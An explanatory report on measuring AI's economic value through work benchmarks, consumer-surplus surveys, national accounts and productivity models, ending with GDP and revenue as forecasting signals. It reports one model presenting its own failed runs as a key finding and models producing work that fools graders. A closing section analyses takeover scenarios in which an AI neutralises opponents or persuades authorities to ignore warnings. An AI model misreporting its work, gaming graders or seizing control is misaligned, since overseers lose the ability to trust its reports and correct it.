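Scores on different tests aren't comparable, because each test has its own tasks and definition of success. GDPval also has more than one version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists an internal second version among the charts OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6.2 in November.

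### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Stewart writes that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee. Each model got one attempt and no human help. Epoch AI's staff then graded the work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's.

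*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

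Complete failure on Epoch AI's test is compatible with a 74 percent success rate on GDPval, mainly because the two tests define success differently. Epoch AI requires a model to meet every criterion, so small failures add up, as they do over the steps of a long job. On AA-Briefcase, which is built from multi-week office projects, Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but fully solved only 3 percent of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. GDPval only requires a model to match one professional's work, which might not meet every criterion on a strict list.

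Epoch AI's tasks also leave more decisions to the model. In October's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that the models in their study did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

The test is also small and excludes some tasks that models can do. A model able to complete 15 percent of such work would still fail all 11 tasks about one time in six. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If the test always drops tasks that models can complete, models will keep failing it even as AI becomes more valuable to Epoch AI.

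An incomplete result can still be worth something, depending on how long a person needs to find and fix the remaining problems, which the score doesn't measure. Some buyers may also accept a lower standard of work. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, and firms pay for contractors' work.

### From scores to dollars

To turn one of these tests into a measure of value, one can credit a model with the price of each job it completes, then subtract what it costs to use:

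net value = chance of success × price − cost of running the model − cost of checking

The price is what the client would otherwise pay a person. If the model fails, the client has to pay that person anyway, so the client saves the price only when the model succeeds. A task with negative net value counts as zero, because the client does better without the model.

Here is an invented test with three tasks. The large model took ten times as much compute to train as the small one.

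| | Translate a page | Build a budget | Make an advert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $40 | $300 | $1,000 | |
| Cost of checking | $10 | $60 | $100 | |
| Small model: chance of success | 80% | 30% | 2% | |
| Small model: running cost | $1 | $5 | $20 | |
| Small model: net value | $21 | $25 | $0 | $46 |
| Large model: chance of success | 95% | 70% | 20% | |
| Large model: running cost | $2 | $10 | $50 | |
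| Large model: net value | $26 | $140 | $50 | $216 |

Net value grew 4.7-fold, so its elasticity with respect to training compute is ln 4.7 / ln 10, or 0.67. The average success rate, which most test makers report, rose only from 37 to 62 percent, an elasticity of 0.22. Weighting the results by price without subtracting costs gives an elasticity of 0.50. With more models, the elasticity would be the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of net value plotted against the logarithm of training compute.

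Patwardhan and colleagues published most of the figures needed for a real version. On the 220 tasks, a professional's work cost $361 on average and checking a model's work cost $86. Running any of the four OpenAI models they analysed cost less than a dollar. If a professional tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the model's work loses, the average costs are:

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task with AI | Saving |
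|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | −$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $342 | $19 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $321 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $307 | $54 |

GPT-5's output was 474 times cheaper than a professional's, but only 1.18 times cheaper once the cost of checking and redoing the work was included. A model has to succeed about 24 percent of the time to cover the cost of checking. Above that level, the saving grows much faster than the success rate. From o4-mini to GPT-5, the success rate rose 1.3-fold and the saving rose 2.9-fold. Value could therefore appear to outpace compute for a while simply because the models had recently passed the break-even point.

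These savings are averages over all tasks, so they understate what users could save by giving models only the work they do well. Models did best on tasks that take under two hours, and even GPT-4o might have saved money for someone who used it selectively. The savings also can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training compute of the four models.

Results on the RLI depend heavily on whether projects or dollars are counted. Manus passed 2.5 percent of the projects at launch but earned only $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the Scale AI total of $143,991, so it must have completed mainly low-priced projects. If the projects Fable 5 completed had an average price, it would have earned about $22,750, or 13 times as much as Manus, although its success rate was only 6.3 times as high.

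RLI projects also cost much more to run than GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety capped computing at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At a 15.8 percent success rate and an average price of $600, Fable 5 would bring in about $95 per attempt, so it would lose money if every attempt used the full $150. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and a real client would choose suitable projects instead of trying all 240. Still, the model with the best RLI score may not have the highest net value.

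A series built this way also needs to weight each job by how often it is ordered. Translating a web page and designing an engagement ring may have the same price, but clients may order one a thousand times as often as the other. The prices humans charge also become a worse guide to value as AI gets cheaper, because clients order many jobs they would never have bought at those prices. The same problem inflated AI GDP at 2023 prices.

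### Results over time and with more compute

Patwardhan and colleagues plotted GDPval scores against release date and found that OpenAI's best models had improved roughly linearly. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a steady rise in points implies a falling elasticity. Suppose the score rises 20 points a year while compute grows 5-fold. The elasticity is 0.43 when the score rises from 20 to 40 percent, but only 0.18 when it rises from 60 to 80 percent. This decline comes from measuring success as a percentage and needn't mean that compute has become less useful.

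Progress seems to have been gradual across a wide range of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found little evidence that AI masters small groups of tasks in sudden jumps. That fits the idea that buyers' different thresholds average out, so a price-weighted total over many kinds of work should also rise fairly smoothly.

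Merali found that experts' grades for unaided models rose 0.51 points out of 7 with each tenfold increase in training compute. This is the most direct evidence on the effect of training compute itself, but the grades have no dollar value.

The best success rate on the RLI rose 6.3-fold in about eight months. Training compute would have grown 2.9-fold in that time if it stayed on its 5-fold annual trend. These figures give a rough elasticity of 1.7, which would mean the success rate outpaced compute. But the Center for AI Safety changed the test over the same period. Early agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until the work improved or the budget ran out.

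Some of the 6.3-fold rise therefore comes from better tools and more inference compute. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in GDPval, where o3 and GPT-5 scored higher when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A fair comparison would require rerunning old models with the new tools and an equal budget. The Center for AI Safety plans to study how results change with spending.

### Missing context

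Paid work usually involves finding out what the client wants, but GDPval and the RLI supply the necessary information at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. To test its effect, they cut the GDPval prompts to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, and GPT-5 did worse.

Someone has to write the longer prompt, and at the average wage in GDPval, an extra hour spent on it would cost about $54, cancelling GPT-5's entire saving. This objection is weaker for the RLI, because freelancers also often work from a self-contained brief. Brand and Burnham expect models that score highly on such tests to change office jobs without replacing the workers, who would spend less time producing documents and more time delegating and checking.

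Fixed tasks can also become easier with age. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of the public GDPval tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model searching the web today can look up what happened. Newer models could therefore score a little higher without being any better at the work.

### Graders' preferences

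Expert graders may reward attractive work over useful work. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first GDPval results partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders could sometimes guess which company's model they were judging, because OpenAI's models used many long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Pairs of graders agreed only 71 percent of the time.

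OpenAI responded by using blind comparisons, several graders for each piece of work, and written reasons for every choice. It also asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They preferred GPT-5's work in 23 percent of the ratings, and their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. A client might still use such work, so the success rate probably understates how often the model saves money.

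The savings calculation omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In the same review, about 3 percent of the ratings of GPT-5's losing work were "catastrophic", for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is roughly 1.8 percent of all tasks. If each such mistake cost $3,000 and the person checking missed every one, the expected loss would be about $55 a task, slightly more than the average saving.

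AI graders are much cheaper than people but can distort a trend badly. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted it until it passed 3.3 percent of older models' projects, the same share as human judges. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. The AI grader still ranked the models almost correctly, which is enough for a leaderboard. But an elasticity depends on ratios, and using the grader's figures would make the elasticity here almost three times too high.

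The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the difficulty of opening and properly inspecting projects in professional software. GPT-5.5 once submitted a convincing AI-generated picture of a bathroom alongside a crude 3D model, and a grader that looked only at the picture would have misjudged the work. Training may make this problem worse, since Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. APEX-Agents is less exposed because its grader mostly checks for specific facts, which Brand and Burnham consider a reasonable approach.

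### Scores that stop at 100 percent

A benchmark's maximum score limits the value it can measure. A perfect score on the RLI would be worth at most $143,991, and perfect work on GDPval would save $275 a task at the current cost of checking.

Patwardhan and colleagues answer that they can keep making comparisons by replacing the human's work with a stronger model's. This would show which model is better but not how much more its work is worth, because a 60 percent win rate against another model doesn't convert to a dollar amount. Kan and colleagues instead start with tasks so hard that the best model scored only 12 percent at launch. This gives models more room to improve before they reach the top score, but it leaves out most of the routine work they already do well. To produce a long series of dollar values, a test maker could keep adding larger jobs and link the old and new sets through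 models that had attempted both, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for benchmarks.

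## Users' gains and national economic statistics

Surveys suggest that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) was worth about $183 billion a year to American users in July 2026, beyond what they paid for it. That was 58 percent more than a year earlier, so users' gains grew much more slowly than compute. The surveys leave out most of what firms gain, and national statistics can't supply the missing amount. Those statistics include the construction of a new data centre as it happens, but they omit much of the value users later get from it.

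### Asking people what they would accept

Sales records can't measure consumer surplus, especially for a service that most people use for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people who use AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. Someone who refuses $50 values a month of access at more than $50.

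A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment they would take to give something up. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that this amount already accounts for the price, because anyone who gives up AI also stops paying for it. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and would pay up to $100 should therefore accept $80 a month to give it up, which is their consumer surplus. In practice, people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so this method tends to give high values.

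A single yes or no says little about one person, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a curve for the whole group:

chance of accepting = Λ(α + β × ln payment)

Here Λ turns any number into a probability, and α and β come from the answers. The median valuation is the payment that half the users would accept. The mean is the area under the matching curve of refusals, from $0 to $500. Then

annual consumer surplus = mean monthly valuation × number of users × 12

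| Survey | People | Mean per month | Median per month | Users | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,491 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | about 2,000 | slightly below March | not given | not given | $183 billion |

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports an earlier, better-known estimate. Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that Americans had gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four large sellers. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation, which multiplies $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months, and puts the result at about 0.33 percent of American GDP. Slides by Collis describe a survey of 2,000 users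 at the end of 2024, but the 2026 paper gives the same $98 for July 2025. Whenever the survey took place, the estimates of $97 billion and $116 billion differ only in the number of users counted, so the increase does not show that each user gained more.

The mean is far above the median because a few people value AI very highly. In March 2026, about 12 percent of the roughly 270 people offered $500 refused it, or about 33 people. The calculation counts each of them at exactly $500, which contributes about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If ten more people had refused, a mean calculated directly from the shares would have been at most about $11 higher. The fitted curve would have moved less because it uses all seven offers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues give no margin of error for the means.

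No participant had to give up their account, and people may answer differently when their choice has no consequences. The participants came from the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and people who answer surveys online probably use AI more than most. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, so the sample could inflate the mean. Other limits lower the estimate. The $500 cap hides the highest valuations, and the user count covers only people aged 18 to 64. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month.

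### Whether the surveys give a growth rate

Consumer surplus grew 1.58-fold from July 2025 to July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, so the elasticity of consumer surplus with respect to computing capacity is ln 1.58 / ln 2.6, or about 0.48. If we use the 5-fold annual trend in training compute instead, the elasticity is 0.28.

The series is short, with three surveys in one year. Surplus grew at a yearly rate of about 1.8-fold up to March and 1.2-fold after that. Nguyen splits each change into growth in users and growth in value per user. Up to March, higher valuations alone account for $31 billion of the $56 billion increase, and extra users alone for $19 billion. Another $5 billion comes from the extra users also having the higher valuations. After March, all the growth came from new users, and the mean valuation fell slightly.

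The user counts are a weak point in the surplus estimates. For July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that 48 percent of adults used generative AI, a figure from a February survey. By August, the share had reached 55 percent in the same survey series. Using 55 percent raises the July 2025 surplus to $133 billion and, if the July 2026 count is up to date, lowers growth over the following year to 38 percent.

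The median leads to a very different answer. It more than tripled, from $3 to $11, in the eight months to March 2026, growing faster than compute by any of the usual measures. However, multiplying a median by the number of users doesn't give a total, and a rise of this size adds little to an average of over $100. The rise suggests that the ordinary user, who could easily have done without AI in 2025, had begun to find it harder to give up.

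The cap could hide growth among the heaviest users, because someone whose valuation rises from $600 to $1,200 counts as $500 both times. To match the 2.6-fold growth of compute, surplus would have had to reach about $302 billion. If the 12 percent above the cap accounted for the entire $119 billion shortfall, their average monthly valuation would have had to rise by roughly $700 in a year. That may be possible for programmers, but it seems more likely that consumer surplus from AI grew more slowly than compute.

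OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew much faster than this surplus, rising about 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Much of that revenue comes from businesses and from other countries, so the two series don't cover the same users. Still, revenue growth overstates the growth in AI's value to its users unless business customers' gains beyond what they pay grew even faster than their spending.

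### GDP-B

Brynjolfsson, Collis and others have proposed a companion to GDP called GDP-B (B for benefits). It adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods, estimated with the same kind of choice experiment, to ordinary output. By this method, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017, and improvements in smartphones, such as better cameras, added 0.63 points, according to Collis.

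By a rough calculation, counting the $67 billion rise in users' surplus from AI in the year to July 2026 would add a little over 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth in a $30 trillion economy. That is more than Facebook added, but not enough to turn ordinary growth into a boom.

GDP-B could also count some benefits twice. Almost half of the people surveyed in March 2026 used AI for work, and they valued it more than others did. If AI makes an employee more productive, GDP may already include the extra output, while the employee also demands a large payment to give up the tool.

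### What statistical offices can see

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) examines which of AI's inputs and outputs official statistics record. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts made AI a distinct category of software, but most of the data for it don't exist yet.

| Part of the AI economy | What official statistics can record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
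| Paid services | Subscriptions and usage fees, in principle | How much AI each industry buys, because surveys group it with other software |
| Free services | Very little on the household side | The use itself and its benefit |
| Computing | Electricity and investment in data centres | Which country's users a data centre serves |
| Staff | Jobs by occupation | Who builds or operates AI, since the work cuts across occupations |
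| Data | The cost of producing it | What it is worth to an AI developer |
| Better services in other industries | What customers spend | Most improvements in quality |

Free use of AI is a large gap in national economic statistics. In May 2025, roughly 4 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for the standard subscription, or about 15.5 million of 400 million. AI built into other products is also hard to find in the statistics. When Microsoft adds an assistant to its office software, statisticians should ideally treat it as a quality improvement and adjust the price index. Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show which industries used the assistant.

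The new rules value data at the cost of producing it, but its value to a developer depends on the model trained with it. The same circularity hampers measures of data quality.

AI can lower measured output while making people better off. Suppose a patient used to pay $100 for a doctor to look at a rash, and a free chatbot now gives equally good advice. The patient saves $100, but the visit disappears from GDP. If the patient spends the $100 on something else, total spending recovers, though perhaps not at once. Coyle and Poquiz call this "output-saving technical change". Statisticians often measure the output of public services by its cost, so a school that used AI to teach equally well for less money would seem to produce less.

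Coyle and Poquiz suggest using growth in electricity use, an input that official statistics measure well, as an indicator of AI use. To measure the output, they propose collecting records of firms' AI purchases and asking people how they spend their time, at work and at home. In the British surveys they examined, about 20 percent of firms used or tested AI, but such surveys rarely measure how much firms use it or what they spend on it.

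### American growth and productivity in 2026

American GDP, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in businesses outside farming, the fastest quarterly growth since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

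Quarterly figures are erratic, so the change over a full year is more informative. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, barely above its average growth of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent.

The longer trend looks more encouraging. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may explain some of the increase, but the period of faster growth began almost three years before ChatGPT was released, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't break the growth down by cause.

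### Data centres count before anyone uses them

GDP adds up spending on what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A data centre counts as investment, so it enters GDP as companies build it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion before anyone uses the data centre.

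Once the centre opens, its effect on GDP depends on who uses it and whether they pay. If households buy $3 billion of subscriptions without cutting other spending, consumption rises by $3 billion. If firms buy the same service, it is an intermediate input, and GDP rises only if those firms produce more with it. Answers that users get for free add nothing to GDP directly.

Construction also adds to GDP growth only when spending on it rises from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical centre the next year, construction contributes the same $4 billion to GDP as before and nothing to growth. If it builds none the year after that, that $4 billion drops out of GDP, even though two data centres are now serving users.

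Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and spending on software grew at 9.6 percent, according to the first official estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the later upward revision of GDP growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, to consumer spending as well as AI construction and software.

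Imports cancelled much of this. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. His breakdown leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which probably uses more domestic labour and materials, so AI's net contribution was likely positive. James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that the main change from the second quarter came from inventories, goods that firms have produced but not yet sold.

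GDP is a poor measure of value to compare with compute. Part of GDP growth is spending on compute, so the comparison is partly between compute and itself. AI GDP has the same problem when it counts training compute as investment. During a construction boom, GDP would rise along with compute even if nobody found a use for the models.

### Why the measured effect on productivity is small

Slow adoption has the most direct evidence. By late 2025, 56 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it supported only 1 to 7 percent of working hours, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. If AI made 5 percent of hours 30 percent more productive, economy-wide output per hour would rise by 1.5 percent. Spread over three years, that would be a noticeable gain of half a percentage point a year. If AI supported only 1 percent of hours, the gain would be a tenth of a point a year,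 too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues found that adoption was concentrated in large corporations and that most firms saw no application for AI in their business. Their evidence predates the wide use of coding agents, so it describes 2026 less well.

Firms may also be making investments that statisticians don't count. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work. Suppose 10 of its 100 employees spend a year on this. Sales fall by a tenth, and so does measured productivity, although the firm has built something useful. In later years it produces more with no visible investment, so its productivity looks better than it is. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Factories went through something similar with electricity, and got the full benefit only after their owners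 had redesigned the buildings around it. The explanation is plausible for AI, but it rests mostly on such precedents, and a firm wasting its money would look the same for the first few years.

National statistics certainly mismeasure some of AI's value, but free chatbots can't account for a large boom missing from them, because the chatbots' benefit to American users grew by about 0.2 percent of GDP in a year. The uncertainty is much greater for AI that firms use as an input. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that quality improvements affected growth in 2025 by at most 4 percentage points, but they didn't believe the true effect was near that limit.

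The remaining possibility is that the real gains are still small. In a McKinsey survey cited by Baily and colleagues, 80 percent of respondents, mostly at large companies, saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their company's overall profit. The software firms Chen and Stratton studied wrote more code with agents but didn't finish significantly more work. A new technology can also be useful without raising the growth rate. Past productivity growth already includes the benefits of earlier computers and software, and as those benefits fade, AI has to replace them before growth can rise above its trend.

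More than one of these explanations could be true, and each of the first three allows for larger measured gains later. Slow adoption is the easiest to test, because if it is the cause, productivity should rise first in the industries that use AI most. The test would need data on firms' AI purchases, which statistical offices don't yet collect.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists can also estimate the effect from the bottom up, starting with experiments on single tasks. Hulten's theorem says that when a task becomes cheaper, the economy gains in proportion to the task's share of total costs. The gain is in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined rather than labour alone. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the version for AI as a product of four numbers:

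productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where it pays × labour's share of cost × saving per task

Suppose an economy spends $100 and AI could help with $20 of the work. Using AI is profitable for a quarter of that work, or $5. Labour accounts for $3 of the $5, and AI saves a third of that labour, or $1. The economy then gets the same output for $99, a gain of about 1 percent.

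Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the United States over ten years. AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, using it would pay for 23 percent of those, labour's share was 0.57 and the saving was 27 percent:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.7 percent

The estimate in the April 2024 draft was at most 0.71 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu later lowered it to 0.66 percent and thought even that might be too high, because early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

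Merali put the results of the second experiment into the same framework in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Workers with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute, and the time per task fell by 8 percent with each year of model progress. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, the gain over a worker without AI would be

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.751

or 175 percent. Merali assumed that using AI always pays, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wage:

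0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9 percent

### What makes Merali's result 28 times larger

Both calculations use the same share of tasks and the same labour share. Merali dropped the 23 percent, raised the saving, and used a productivity gain where Acemoglu had used a cost saving. The two differ because a worker who is 175 percent more productive does a job in 1/2.751 of the time, which is a saving of 63.6 percent. The table shows the changes one at a time.

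| Calculation | Gain over ten years | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% | |
| AI pays for every task it can do | 3.1% | 4.3 |
| Saving of 63.6% instead of 27% | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Productivity gain of 175% entered as the saving | 19.9% | 2.75 |

The last step is hard to defend. Labour on the affected tasks makes up only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3 percent, of all costs. Even if AI did all that work at no cost, the economy could produce only about 13 percent more with the resources saved. Merali's 20 percent exceeds that limit, even though the calculation assumes that the mix of tasks in the economy stays the same. About 7 percent is more consistent with Merali's own evidence. Using the tenth year's saving instead of the fifth's gives 8.6 percent and better fits a claim about the whole decade.

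The starting gain is also uncertain, because average time per task fell by only 6 percent in the experiment. With that figure as the starting gain and the same yearly progress, the estimate after five years is 4.3 percent.

Once the saving is measured consistently, the largest remaining difference between Acemoglu's and Merali's estimates is the share of tasks on which they assume using AI saves money. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision and looks too low for language models, now that a given level of performance costs so much less. Merali's 100 percent is too high, because running the model is often the smallest part of the cost. On GDPval, GPT-5's output cost less than a dollar per task, but after people checked the work and redid the failures, the saving was only about 15 percent.

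Both calculations still use the 19.9 percent figure from a 2023 estimate of what language models could help with. Agents can now do work that those models couldn't. If the true share were twice as high, every result in the table would double.

The formula also covers only existing tasks that get cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channels, above all research, and argues that wider use of computing in research could double productivity growth. Baily and colleagues similarly distinguish technologies that raise output once, as workplaces adopt them, such as the light bulb, from those that keep raising it by helping people make further discoveries, such as the microscope. They see signs that generative AI is the second kind, but Hulten's theorem, used this way, counts only a one-time gain.

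Official statistics can't yet settle the disagreement. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first figure for annual productivity growth. A month later the bureau revised it to 2.4 percent, a change more than four times as large as the effect Acemoglu estimates. A gain of 7 percent over the decade, about 0.7 points a year, might become visible after several years, but it would still be difficult to attribute to AI.

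Even the optimistic projection implies that value grows much more slowly than compute. If firms used AI for every task it could help with, the corrected formula would give a saving of 5.1 percent of all costs with the models in Merali's experiment, and 8.6 percent after ten more years of progress. Over those ten years, the value of AI would grow 1.7-fold while training compute, growing 5-fold a year, would increase about 10 million-fold, which is an elasticity of 0.03. If use also spread from a tenth of those tasks to all of them, the elasticity would be about 0.18. With a fixed list of tasks, value can never exceed the cost of the work that AI replaces, so it must eventually fall behind compute. It could keep pace for longer only if AI took on many more kinds of work or produced things that people can't make today.

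## Revenue and GDP as indicators in AI forecasts

Forecasters use AI revenue and GDP to judge how close AI is to transforming the economy, but both can mislead. GDP growth may speed up only after the most important events have happened. In 2025, revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, while benchmark scores rose more slowly than they expected. In autumn 2026, revenue growth slowed just as one group of forecasters concluded that AI research was speeding up.

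### GDP doubling times

The AI researcher Paul Christiano used world GDP to define takeoff speed, or how suddenly advanced AI transforms the world. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. At its usual growth of about 3 percent a year, world output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff means growth about six times as fast as usual.

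Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) quotes this definition and one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra calls AI transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, for example 30 percent a year instead of 3 percent, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. Because her definition assumes full use, slow adoption can't delay the date at which AI qualifies.

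### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo argues that forecasts should be about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI capabilities would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might come from different capabilities and after different delays. Anyone who uses GDP as a warning sign therefore has to explain why the two should arrive together.

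AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on revenue or GDP. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas a political faction could make good use of a single system that costs a million dollars a day. Companies also need years to design products and build factories, while a political or military takeover can be quicker. An AI system with harmful goals might not even need to take over if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the people who warn about it. During a cold war, governments could also hoard their best AI, so that it never reaches the market.

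Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

The essay also describes a case that Christiano's definition would misclassify. A government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, but too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow, although the decisive event came early and with little warning. Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures come first, people are worried about AI, and many different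 systems and developers exist.

According to a later comment by Kokotajlo on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then use a system across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Christiano also objected to the colonial precedent. Kokotajlo took that objection seriously but kept the same view, and asked for more people to argue the other side.

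The disagreement is largely about whether adopting AI takes longer than making the next big improvement to it. Recent evidence supports both sides. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But generative AI supported only 1 to 7 percent of American working hours in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.

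Kokotajlo's argument supports the claim that GDP is a noisy signal better than it supports the claim, made in the later comment, that the point of no return will probably come first. The first claim alone implies that ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is poor evidence that dangerous AI is far away.

### Six years to the size of the world economy

Revenue responds faster than GDP, since it rises as soon as customers pay. You and Bye calculate how long its recent growth could continue. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate was roughly a thousandth of the world economy. The time until the two are equal is

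years = ln(world output / AI revenue) / ln(annual growth factor of revenue)

If revenue triples every year, a 1,000-fold increase takes ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation to argue that either revenue growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, but they don't consider it a reasonable forecast. On the same trend, the two companies' revenue would equal the annual increase in world GDP in less than four years.

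The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. The research firm Exponential View puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, about twice the two companies' revenue, but starting from that figure shortens the projected time by only about seven months.

| Annual growth of revenue | Years until it equals world output |
|---|---|
| 4.7-fold, as in 2025 | 4.5 |
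| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 2.4-fold, as in autumn 2026 | 7.9 |
| 2-fold | 10 |
| 3-fold at first, with the growth rate falling 30 percent at each doubling | more than 50 |

The last row uses a slowdown that Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, considered plausible for the AI industry. Erdil cites internet companies as a precedent. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, reached $800 billion, and then grew about ten times more slowly. If AI revenue slowed as in the last row, it would still grow far faster than revenue in most industries for several years, so a forecaster couldn't yet tell which row it was following.

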